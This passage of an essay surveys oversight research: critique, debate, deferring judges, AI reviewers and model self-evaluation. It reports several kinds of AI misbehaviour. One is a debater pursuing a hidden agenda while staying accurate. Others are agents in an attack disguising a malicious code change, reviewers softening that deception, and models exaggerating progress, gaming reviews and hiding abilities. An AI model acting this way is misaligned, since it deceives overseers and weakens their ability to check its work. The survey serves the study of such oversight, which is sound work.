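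The book experiment gives some support to each of the first two possibilities. GPT-3 confused characters and could read only a few pages at a time, and a better model would do better on both counts. But a person who read only the chapter summaries would also miss a theme that was missing from all of them. Giving teams of people the same split tasks as teams of models would help distinguish the two explanations. One clear limit of reasoning itself is that it cannot make up for missing evidence. If the memo doesn't include the start time of the porters' shifts, no number of copies can work it out from the memo.

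## Critique and debate as help for a human judge

An official may struggle to say how good the bus memo is as a whole. The job becomes easier once someone points out that the memo's forecast relies on buses that its budget cuts, because the official can then read the two paragraphs, see whether they conflict and decide how much it matters. A critique is a statement like this one that names a particular flaw in a piece of work. A person may need only a minute to confirm a flaw that took hours to find, so a model could look for flaws and a person could confirm them.

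Critiques are better at showing that work is bad than that it is good. One confirmed flaw can be enough to reject a memo, but if ten critiques of a memo all turn out to be mistaken, it may still contain a flaw the critic missed. Some critiques also raise a question as hard as the original one. If a model objects that free buses would damage the local economy, the official has to forecast their effect on the economy to judge the objection.

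### Flaws that models notice but don't state

In the main early test of critiques, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. They asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. People who saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. When the model had also written the summary, people with help found a flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% without help, and gave the summaries a lower average rating, 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

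To test whether the critiques helped people find real flaws or just led them to complain more, the researchers had writers produce summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. People found the flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers judged about the same share of all complaints valid in both conditions (71% and 73%), so the extra complaints were mostly no worse than the usual ones.

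Saunders and colleagues also compared how well the same model could generate, discriminate and criticise. They put the three abilities on one scale by measuring the quality of the summaries each would yield:

- **Generation:** the model writes one summary.
- **Discrimination:** the model writes two summaries and keeps the one it rates as less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique:** the model writes two summaries and a critique of each. People judge how serious the stated flaws are, and the summary with the less serious flaw wins.

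Summaries selected through critique were worse than those selected through discrimination, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. If the model's critiques expressed everything that affected its ratings, the two methods should have selected summaries of about the same quality. This suggests that a model may notice flaws it does not state. Saunders and colleagues also raise a less worrying explanation, that a model may recognise a style common in flawed summaries without knowing what is wrong with a particular one. Critique also did worse than discrimination on a logic puzzle, but it did better on addition and on reading questions.

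Either explanation is a problem for subjective work, where a good editor can often tell that a paragraph is lifeless before being able to say why. Critiques are also not always easier to judge than the work itself. People comparing two critiques of a summary agreed with each other about 75% of the time, no more than when they compared two summaries.

### Debate and consultancy

A critique can itself be wrong or misleading, and a judge who can't assess the work may not be able to tell. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, someone has an incentive to point this out:

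1. The judge receives a question and two possible answers.
2. Two copies of a model each argue for one answer.
3. Each copy reads the other's argument and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge picks a winner, and in training the winner receives the reward.

Proponents of debate hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, because an opponent can point the judge to the weakest step in a false argument.

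Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In many experiments they assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it is right only half the time. In open consultancy the model chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to how people use a chatbot, and it is harder for debate to beat.

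*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes mixed results from experiments in 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a story they could not see. The advantage weakens when judges can read the text, so some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting useful passages. Kenton and colleagues used weaker models to judge stronger ones in mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains.

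Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate in which no model has to defend an answer it would reject. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. Another copy, the critic, decides whether to agree. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They used 976 programming problems, which test cases can check, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out a rule and produce a grid that exactly matches a hidden one.

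The baseline, open consultancy, used the same proposer but no critic. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and incorrect ones, so a judge who approved everything would do badly. They also examined whether judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judges who checked for themselves, consultancy → debate |
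|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues consider this the more robust estimate. A second consultant did not help that judge as much as a critic did, so the benefit did not come from more computation alone.

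In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The drop in wrong approvals matters most when developers train a model on the verdicts. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic in these pairs was better at classifying solutions than a judge who saw only the solution, and that the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections rather than test them. Because these two differences occurred together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. It does show that debate can fail to help even when a model is better at checking than at solving, since that was true in all five pairs.

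Where debate helped, the replies added almost nothing, since judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate in 94–99% of cases. The benefit therefore came from a single independent critique, at least when the models were not training on the result. All the tasks had an answer key, and all the judges were models. Elasky and colleagues think debate might also expose a hidden assumption in a research plan or an inconsistency in a piece of writing, but they did not test this.

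### Judges who defer

Human judges can also accept a model's argument without testing it. In the 2022 experiments by Bowman and colleagues, non-experts who discussed hard questions with a model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, people who ended with the right answer had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who ended with a wrong one (5.6). In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. If the improvement came from questioning the model, one might expect people who ended with the right answer to have sent more messages.

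Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Someone who knows 30% of the answers, and defers on the rest to a model that is right 75% of the time, would score 82.5% without evaluating any arguments. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The message counts don't prove that people did this, because hard questions would also lead to longer conversations. The pattern also did not appear on questions about a text. But simple deference could explain part of the benefit, so an oversight method should have to outperform it.

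Recchia and colleagues then chose questions in areas people would know little about: law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each of 192 people discussed four questions with a model that had answered exactly three correctly when asked directly. They were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both sides, which is similar to a one-round debate. This made no significant difference overall, but it did make them more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with model judges. Since the purpose of oversight is to catch the model's mistakes, this is a point in favour of showing judges both sides.

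In a second experiment, 106 freelancers saw a model's answer to each of 48 questions and researched each question online for about twenty minutes. Half also received a list from the model of things to look up. The two groups scored 73% and 74%, and ten people who researched the questions without AI help scored 73%. After their research, people were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. People may have treated any detail they could confirm as support for the conclusion.

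Hiding the model's answer from the judge might reduce this bias, but judges can often guess it. For example, someone assessing whether a model is trustworthy knows what the model would say. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods and that their results provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

### Two good edits of one essay

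The questions in these experiments all had right answers. Saunders and colleagues mention mixed results from earlier experiments in which people debated claims about film reviews, but what a review says is still largely a matter of fact. Debate faces a different difficulty when both sides have reasonable positions.

Two editors might revise an essay against closing a town's library. The essay opens with the author's memory of getting a first library card and later gives a page of borrowing figures. One editor cuts the memory and opens with the figures, while the other keeps the memory and reduces the figures to a sentence. A debater for the first version can truthfully say that it gets to the point and offers evidence councillors can check, and a debater for the second that it gives readers a reason to care. Each can also fairly criticize the other's version, because the first is dry and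 the second is slow.

A debate could still reveal that the first version misquotes a figure, or that the second has removed the only support for a claim in the conclusion. Readers with different tastes could agree on those points. The debate could also help a judge decide which version suits a stated purpose, such as persuading a budget committee. But if nobody has said whom the essay is for, the judge has to rely on personal taste. If the rules also require a winner, the result will look like a finding about quality. Models trained on such verdicts would learn that judge's taste and whatever style of argument the judge finds persuasive.

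A debate could instead end with a description of the readers each version would suit, or with a verdict that both are acceptable. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that on subjective tasks it may be impossible to produce work that nobody can criticise. They suggest that critiques could still help a model adapt to individuals, because people could rank the flaws they care about without having to find them all. An author who minds "slow" more than "dry" would choose the first version. Using critiques to learn what somebody wants is easier to justify than using them to prove that one version is better.

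### Honest debaters with something to gain

Even when the judge reaches the right verdict, the debaters choose what else the judge learns. Suppose the second version of the library essay is better for its readers. The debater arguing for it could defend cutting the figures by accurately listing every mistake the council has made in its statistics. The judge would choose the right version but might also come to distrust the council, whose record was irrelevant to the question.

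Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse this freedom mathematically. Their debater has a task objective, Φ, which is to win, and a hidden objective, Ψ. It picks the strategy that maximises the expected value of

Φ + λΨ, subject to the expected value of Φ being at least γ

Here λ is the weight on the hidden objective and γ is the lowest acceptable win rate. If many strategies reach that rate, the debater can choose the one that best serves its hidden objective.

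Holland and colleagues apply this to a form of debate in which one debater works through a long computation and reports a probability at each step. Its opponent can challenge a report, but the judge rejects the report only if its error exceeds a fixed tolerance. The debater can therefore shift its reports slightly up or down, depending on some hidden fact, and still win. These shifts bias the random outcome of each step, as weighting a coin biases its tosses. If a coin favours one side by 51% to 49%, ten tosses reveal almost nothing about which side that is. After 10,000 tosses, guessing the side that came up more often would be right about 98% of the time. Similarly, the information revealed by the debate grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift, until the hidden fact is fully revealed.

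The result is a theorem about how much information a transcript contains. It doesn't show that a judge's beliefs would change or that any existing model behaves this way, and a judge who learns an additional truth isn't necessarily worse off. Still, it shows that accurate reports and a correct verdict do not rule out a hidden agenda. Holland and colleagues propose having the opponent look for small errors that persist across many rounds, which leaves less room for a hidden agenda but gives the judge more work. A debater arguing about an essay has far more freedom, since nothing determines which true points it should raise.

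### A guarantee for arguments built on human judgment

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider claims that depend on many smaller human judgments. Their protocol has two debaters, Alice and Bob:

1. Alice divides her claim into smaller claims and states which of them are true.
2. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims, in which case she loses, or picks one to dispute.
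3. They repeat the process on the disputed claim, down to a fixed depth.
4. A person judges the last small claim directly.

Li and colleagues give the example of a statistical assumption that everyone agrees to accept if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 support it. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so she has misdescribed at least 17 of her 66. By checking one of the 66 at random, Bob has about a one in four chance of catching an error. If she had claimed only 50 papers, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol forbids arguments that so few errors could overturn, because people's judgments of individual papers are too uncertain to support them.

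Fractional block sensitivity, ρ, measures how fragile an argument is. Bob can choose a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, or 1/ρ^*d* over *d* levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/64, so 293 attempts would give him a 99% chance of exposing a false claim. If every claim had 99 parts, checking the whole bottom level would mean judging 970,299 claims. If Alice argued that the bus memo is sound because all twenty paragraphs are sound, Bob could need many more attempts, since any one paragraph could overturn the conclusion and ρ would be 20.

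Li and colleagues prove that if the original claim is true, Alice can win by being honest, whatever Bob does. If it is false, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the protocol honestly, whatever Alice does. This holds for every individual question, whereas the previous best protocol for such problems was reliable only on average. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgment only by asking for answers.

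In these guarantees, human judgment defines what is correct. If people misjudge most of the papers in the same way, the debate will reach the wrong conclusion even when it works as designed. The debaters must also agree in advance on how the smaller claims combine, and nobody has such a rule for the library essay. One editor's taste could serve as the standard, but then the protocol would only establish what that editor would conclude.

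*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for a person who makes mistakes while checking, though it studies one model answering questions rather than a debate. Its method requires claims that are either true or false. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected. If a person gets each check right 95% of the time, and any failed check means rejection, a true claim that needs ten checks might pass only about 60% of the time.

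### AI reviewers in use

Some work is already too large for people to review without AI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, and delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack.

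The reviewing agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The reviewers also tended to adopt the perspective of the agent they were reviewing. For example, one of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description, and the reviewer's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reviewer about it, it suggested that the first reviewer might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change.

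Spot checks were hard because short excerpts made little sense without context, and the reviewers produced over a thousand pages of analysis. METR saw no clear case of a reviewer lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. It believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but people could not have done the work in the time available.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar problems from one researcher's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A separate copy of the model gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work if the researcher told it not to trust existing descriptions. On harder projects, the quality reviewers reported could correlate surprisingly poorly with actual progress, partly because runs in which the model cheated and exaggerated looked better but accomplished less.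 A developer who kept the best-reviewed of ten attempts could therefore end up with one of the worst. When models arranged their own reviews, they sometimes gave the reviewer instructions that made it less critical.

These are one researcher's impressions, without figures, and newer models may do better. The researcher gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work.

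Redwood Research also reports that reviewers missed cheating much more often when nobody had told them what kind to look for. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how well models detect a specified kind of misbehaviour in transcripts that people had already labelled. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best models caught nearly all attempts to cheat on a task and about 80% of cases in which a model hid its abilities. They conclude that such reviewers are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 transcripts showed a model hiding its abilities, the reviewer would flag 80 of them, miss 20, and also flag 495 innocent ones. Somebody would have to read all 575 flagged transcripts to confirm the 80.

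## How well models rank and score their own outputs

A model judging its own condolence letters has a vaguer task than a reviewer searching transcripts for a specified kind of cheating. The model can rank several drafts, score a single draft, or point out what is wrong with a draft. A developer who wants the best of eight letters needs only a ranking. The developer needs scores that mean the same thing across letters to decide whether even the best one is good enough to send, and a list of faults to get a better ninth letter.

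A model may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it could give every letter 9 out of 10 and still choose well between any two of them. Saunders and colleagues found that the summarising models they tested were better at rating summaries than at stating what was wrong with them. The premise that a model can tell its better outputs from its worse ones is mainly about ranking, which is also the ability with the most encouraging evidence.

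### Choosing among drafts

Motwani and colleagues measure ranking by how much a model gains from choosing among its own outputs. The model writes *N* outputs for the same request and selects one:

generation-verification gap = expected quality of the selected output − expected quality of a single output

Suppose a model writes four letters whose quality, out of 100, is 40, 55, 65 and 80. A letter picked at random would score 60 on average. Compared with that average, selecting the 80 gains 20 points, selecting the 65 gains 5, and selecting the 55 loses 5. The gap is the average of these gains and losses over many requests, so it can be positive even if the model often chooses badly.

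When there are only two drafts, the gap is a product:

gap = average difference in quality × (judge's accuracy − ½)

Accuracy here gives more weight to pairs that are further apart in quality. If two letters differ by 10 points on average and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, its choice scores 2 points more on average than a random pick. A perfect judge would add only 5. The gap is zero if all the drafts are equally good or the judge does no better than chance, and negative if the judge tends to prefer the worse draft. Motwani and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised version of the training procedure, a small enough step towards the preferred drafts raises average quality whenever the gap is positive.

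To see whether the gap exists for fiction, the researchers had two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, write several stories for each prompt. Each model compared every pair of its own stories and selected the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, then compared the selected story with five others they had held back. The selected stories won more than half the time, even when the model chose from only two. Their win rate rose as the model had more stories to choose from, and it was always higher for the larger model.

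This experiment used GPT-5.2's preferences to define quality, so the result shows that a small model's choices agree with a stronger model's more often than chance. Any taste the two models share would count as skill at judging quality.

### Training on one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues then turned the comparisons into a training method, Rubric Curriculum RL. A frozen copy of the original model acts as the judge, so the judge stays the same while the policy changes:

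1. The policy writes eight stories for one prompt.
2. The frozen copy compares all 28 pairs on a single criterion, such as whether the plot is coherent.
3. Each story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beat.
4. After 100 training steps a second criterion joins the first, and another follows every 100 steps until there are thirteen.

The newest criterion always counts for half the reward, and the older ones share the other half equally. With five criteria, for example, each of the four older ones counts for 12.5%.

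One reason to judge each criterion separately is that an overall verdict gives little information about any one of them. A story might win for its plot despite lifeless dialogue, and training would then reinforce the dialogue too. Suppose a judge weighs *K* criteria equally and gives one overall preference. Motwani and colleagues calculate that, if neither comparison is lopsided, this preference carries about 1/*K*² as much statistical information about any one criterion as a direct comparison on that criterion would, or about 1/169 as much with thirteen criteria.

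The researchers added criteria gradually to avoid over-optimisation. When they trained on a single criterion, stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. Adding a new criterion at that point changes the training target before quality falls. The order of the criteria seems not to matter, since three random orders worked at least as well as the planned progression from following the prompt to originality.

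The table compares the full method with versions that lack one or both of its main features. GPT-5.2 judged the stories. The health results are improvements in HealthBench score, and the consensus subset uses only criteria that several physicians validated.

| How the judge gave rewards | Stories: wins against the original model | HealthBench | HealthBench, consensus subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, fixed rubric | 57.5% | +8.3% | +7.5% |
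| Comparisons, all criteria from the start | 69.6% | – | – |
| Scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7% | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9% | +14.6% | +25.4% |
| Scores, separate rubric for each question | – | +13.5% | +10.5% |

For stories, most of the benefit came from having the judge compare instead of score. For health replies, most of it came from adding criteria gradually, and scores worked nearly as well as comparisons. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the criteria. A judge can score a reply by checking whether it lists a drug's side effects, but there is no natural scale for how clear a plot is. Comparisons also give the policy something to learn from when scores are tied. If the judge gives all eight stories 8 out of 10, subtracting the average leaves eight zeros, but a comparison always produces a winner.

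Three professional annotators who had engaged with creative writing each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. This is better evidence that the stories had improved than GPT-5.2's verdicts, though three annotators cannot represent readers who differ as much as the trained and general readers did in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment.

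A win rate shows how often one story beats another but not by how much. On a benchmark that scores how well a story works in ten required elements, the trained model rose from 77.0 to 80.9, barely above the 80.3 it reached with a fixed rubric. Claude 4.5 Opus, another judge, preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but gave them slightly lower scores when it rated each story alone (40.0 against 40.8). A modest improvement in most stories can therefore produce a high win rate. This may partly explain why the 8% that Ye and Benton's small story-writing model recovered looks so much worse.

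### Who writes the criteria

No human graded a story during this training, and no stronger model taught the policy, but the researchers specified the judge's thirteen story criteria by hand. These criteria reflect a particular taste, such as a preference for showing feelings over stating them and for endings that leave some mystery. A reader who likes plain moral tales would choose different criteria.

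The researchers drew their thirteen criteria for health replies from HealthBench's own rubrics and an earlier set of health criteria, so some of the gain may come from telling the model what the test rewards. That alone would not explain why the method beat training on a separate rubric for each question, since those rubrics also came from HealthBench.

Having the model write the list of criteria might work less well. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that models are better at judging whether a given answer is acceptable than at writing out the acceptable answers, and that the sets they write have gaps. Coming up with criteria is closer to writing out answers than to judging them. If asked, a model might reliably detect that a letter presumes a faith the family does not hold, but never include that check in its own list. Motwani and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of criteria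 to future work.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Motwani and colleagues give a more exact version of the argument that a judge, unlike a writer, doesn't have to search for a good text. Anyone who can judge can also write, very slowly, by trying one text after another until one passes, so judging is easier only to the extent that it avoids this search. Computer scientists study a precise version of this idea as P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Motwani and colleagues expect the difference in difficulty between writing and judging to be greater in creative work, because a good story also has to be new and familiar texts are the easiest to find.

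Judging work on a matter of taste is less certain than checking mathematics. Someone checking a completed sudoku makes sure that no digit repeats in any row, column or box. This takes none of the solver's skill, and a careful checker cannot get it wrong. A story has no equivalent rules, and judging it takes much of the same knowledge of people and language as writing it. The judge still doesn't have to search for a good story, but cannot be certain of the judgment. Motwani and colleagues acknowledge that choosing with an approximate judge can raise the expected quality without guaranteeing that any one choice is right.

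Originality may be especially hard for a model to judge by comparing stories. It is usually shown only a few at once, so a plot it has already given to thousands of users can look original in every comparison. Still, the model has trained on more fiction than anyone could read, which should help it recognise a stale plot.

Even in mathematics, a model does not always gain by choosing among its answers. *Mind the Gap* (2024) tested this on school mathematics problems with seven sizes of the model Qwen-1.5. Keeping only the answers that each model rated most highly raised accuracy by 7.4 points for the model with 7 billion parameters but lowered it by 5.6 points for the one with 14 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 3.2 points when it instead chose through a tournament between its answers.

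For factual questions, the gap may depend on how often the fact appeared in training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found a robust gap only within a certain range of exposure to them. It also cites work on other kinds of tasks where models were better at producing answers than at checking them. Developers therefore have to measure the gap for each model, task and selection method.

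### Confidence in answers that somebody can check

The scores a model gives its individual outputs can be poorly calibrated, or they can fail to discriminate between right and wrong answers. If each score is a probability of being right, the model is well calibrated when answers given a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. It discriminates well when right answers get higher probabilities than wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to trust.

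Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested how well models with up to 52 billion parameters could judge their own answers to questions in areas such as trivia, arithmetic and programming. They showed each model one of its answers and measured the probability it assigned to the answer being true. Larger models were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and checking seemed to improve faster with size than answering did. The probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included examples of the task, and less so without them.

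The models tended to rate their own answers as more plausible, which made those answers harder to judge accurately. They did considerably better when they saw several of their answers before judging one, just as comparison had helped them with the stories.

A model assigns a probability to an answer as it produces it, and developers can use this as a measure of confidence without further computation. Asking the model to check its answer takes more computation, so it is worthwhile only if it separates right answers from wrong ones better than that probability does. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared the two methods in five small models on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, checking raised one model's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.89. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the same model improved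 only from 0.59 to 0.67. Another model fell from 0.56 to 0.36, which means it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

The usefulness of checking also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Phalod's main baseline averaged the probabilities of the words in each answer to avoid penalising long answers. Without this correction, the baseline was often a better guide than the model's check.

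A plausible explanation for the contrast is that a model rechecking its work can catch a slip in reasoning but not a misconception, which will seem just as right the second time. Phalod warns that the two sets of questions do not cleanly separate slips from misconceptions. If the explanation is right, a model rereading its work is also unlikely to catch a cliché it did not recognise while writing.

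Misconceptions also undermine the popular test of asking a model the same question several times and trusting the answer it keeps giving. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. The confidence the models stated with their answers had an AUROC of 0.96 and 0.94, respectively, while agreement with three further attempts had an AUROC of only 0.77 and 0.79. DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine wrong answers in all three further attempts, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight. Similarly, if all eight drafts of a letter contain the same consoling phrase, the repetition shows only that the model tends to use that phrase.

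The stated confidence was less stable than one would expect from its AUROC. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for a probability, the stated probability changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. The rewording alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. If a developer sends out only letters that score at least 8 out of 10, rewording the prompt could change a similar share of decisions.

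Mistakes in the answer key can make a model's judgment look worse than it is. Before Meyer and colleagues corrected their key by hand, several right answers were marked wrong, so the models seemed overconfident about them. In a related test, DeepSeek Flash wrote short biographical claims and Claude Sonnet 5 checked them against Wikipedia. Sonnet marked 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted by the articles, and the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts. Subjective tasks have no answer key to correct, so nobody can use this method to tell whether a model is overconfident about a letter or the reader just has different tastes.

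### Better questions than "how confident are you?"

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 38 kinds of task. Besides stating their confidence, the models rated, from 1 to 10, such things as how much effort the task had taken and how able they were to do it. Stated confidence was usually too high. Effort ratings were less optimistic and often predicted failure better, particularly on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning. Confidence and ability ratings were better predictors when the task was to recall facts.

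With the best of seven ratings for each model, average AUROC was 7 to 10 percentage points higher than with confidence alone. Choosing the best rating after seeing the results somewhat overstates the gain, but effort was the best rating often enough that luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The ratings also helped some models decide when not to answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28% of the hard questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline after considering its confidence, it got 35% of its answers right, and when it could decline after considering effort, it got 39% right. Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly improved, although its ratings helped predict which questions it would fail, so a model can produce useful ratings without using them to decide when to decline.

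Failure was harder to predict on subjective tasks than on objective ones, even with the rating that predicted it best for each kind of task. Unlike writing a condolence letter, the subjective tasks tested, such as judgments about morality or emotion, had reference answers, so the researchers could mark responses right or wrong.

Models' estimates of their own accuracy in different subjects can be far too high or far too low. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models estimate their accuracy in 20 academic subjects. Qwen2.5-7B overestimated itself by 25 percentage points on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which answered 93% of the questions correctly, underestimated itself by 68. Fourteen of the models gave more accurate estimates than they would have by guessing 50% for every subject.

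Yin and colleagues gave each of 18 models a record of 50 questions with comments from simulated users, who sometimes accepted wrong answers, questioned right ones or said nothing useful. With this record, 15 of the models made worse estimates of their own accuracy than they did without it. Fifty questions spread over many subjects give little evidence about each one, and missing comments did more harm than mistaken ones. When the researchers told the models their true accuracy in each subject, all 18 could repeat it exactly, so a model that reports its accuracy correctly may only be repeating what it was told.

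### Predicting what a judge will say

When nobody can mark an answer right or wrong, a model can still try to predict how an outside judge will rate it. If its predictions were accurate, the model could pick its best draft, or pass a hard request to a stronger model, without consulting the judge each time.

In *RPRA* (2026), Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues had eleven models predict, before answering a question, whether a model judge would grade the answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The larger models did fairly well, particularly those trained to reason, while the smaller ones usually did no better than guessing. The small models improved greatly when the prompt included a report card giving their most common grade on each set of questions. Further training on past grades had a similar effect. With a report card, though, a model can succeed by recognising the type of question and repeating the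 usual grade. That is enough to decide which requests to pass on, but not to choose between two drafts of the same letter.

Ashley and colleagues also noticed that their judge gave the models more varied grades when it graded their answers to a question together than when it graded each one alone. Like the story results, this suggests that a judge grading one draft at a time will miss differences it could have seen by comparing drafts side by side.

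These questions mostly had reference answers, which the judge could consult. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended requests. They had Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not yet trained to follow instructions, answer each request and predict how GPT-5.4 would rate the answer, from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4's rating was among the model's five most likely predictions 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training on just 160 requests raised this to 88%. The trained model's predictions also moved closer to the ratings of two judges from other companies, so it had learned more than GPT-5.4's quirks.

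Random guessing is an easy standard to beat here because most of the judge's ratings fell in the middle of the scale. A model that predicted the same middling rating for every answer would also beat it, without distinguishing good answers from bad. The untrained model was least accurate for very high and very low ratings, which matter most when choosing the best draft or rejecting a bad one. Training reduced this weakness, partly because Zhang and colleagues included more of the rare ratings.

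As Zhang and colleagues point out, all the judges were models, so the results show how well one model can anticipate others but not whether people would agree. The same design would work with human ratings, and this is more practical because 160 examples are enough to help. A hospice could plausibly collect 160 letter ratings from bereaved families, but not 100,000.

### Finding what is wrong

Models can sometimes identify what to change in a piece of work, which a score of 6 out of 10 does not show. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), one copy of a model described the errors in a solution and another copy revised it. For a model with 12 billion parameters, training on the results worked nearly as well as training with correct labels, though smaller models fell further short.

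On harder problems, a model can gain almost nothing from checking its own work. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, had Qwen3-8B write a solution, check it and revise it for up to 20 rounds. On science questions that the model had failed in every preliminary attempt, it answered 1.5% correctly without checking and 2.1% with it. On mathematics problems, the checker's scores rose over the rounds while accuracy stayed the same. Had the task been revising a letter, which has no answer key, a developer would have seen only the rising scores.

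Wu and Raghunathan noticed that the model could often find the flaw if it saw a correct solution next to the faulty one. It then no longer had to solve the problem, only to spot where the two solutions diverged. They used this to train a better checker:

1. One copy of the model sees a problem, a faulty attempt and a reference solution, and explains what is wrong.
2. Another copy sees only the problem and the attempt, and trains to give the same feedback.
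3. It also earns a reward for correctly accepting or rejecting the attempt.
4. Once trained, the checker works on new problems without any reference solution.

With this checker, accuracy on the hardest science questions rose to 21.0%, compared with 8.0% for a model about thirty times larger without a checker. Rewarding the checker only for correct verdicts had helped very little on mathematics, so learning to explain the errors was essential. When the researchers supplied correct verdicts and varied only the comments, even the untrained checker's comments added 5.2 points on the less extreme mathematics problems, compared with just saying the solution seemed wrong. The trained checker's comments added another 3.2 points.

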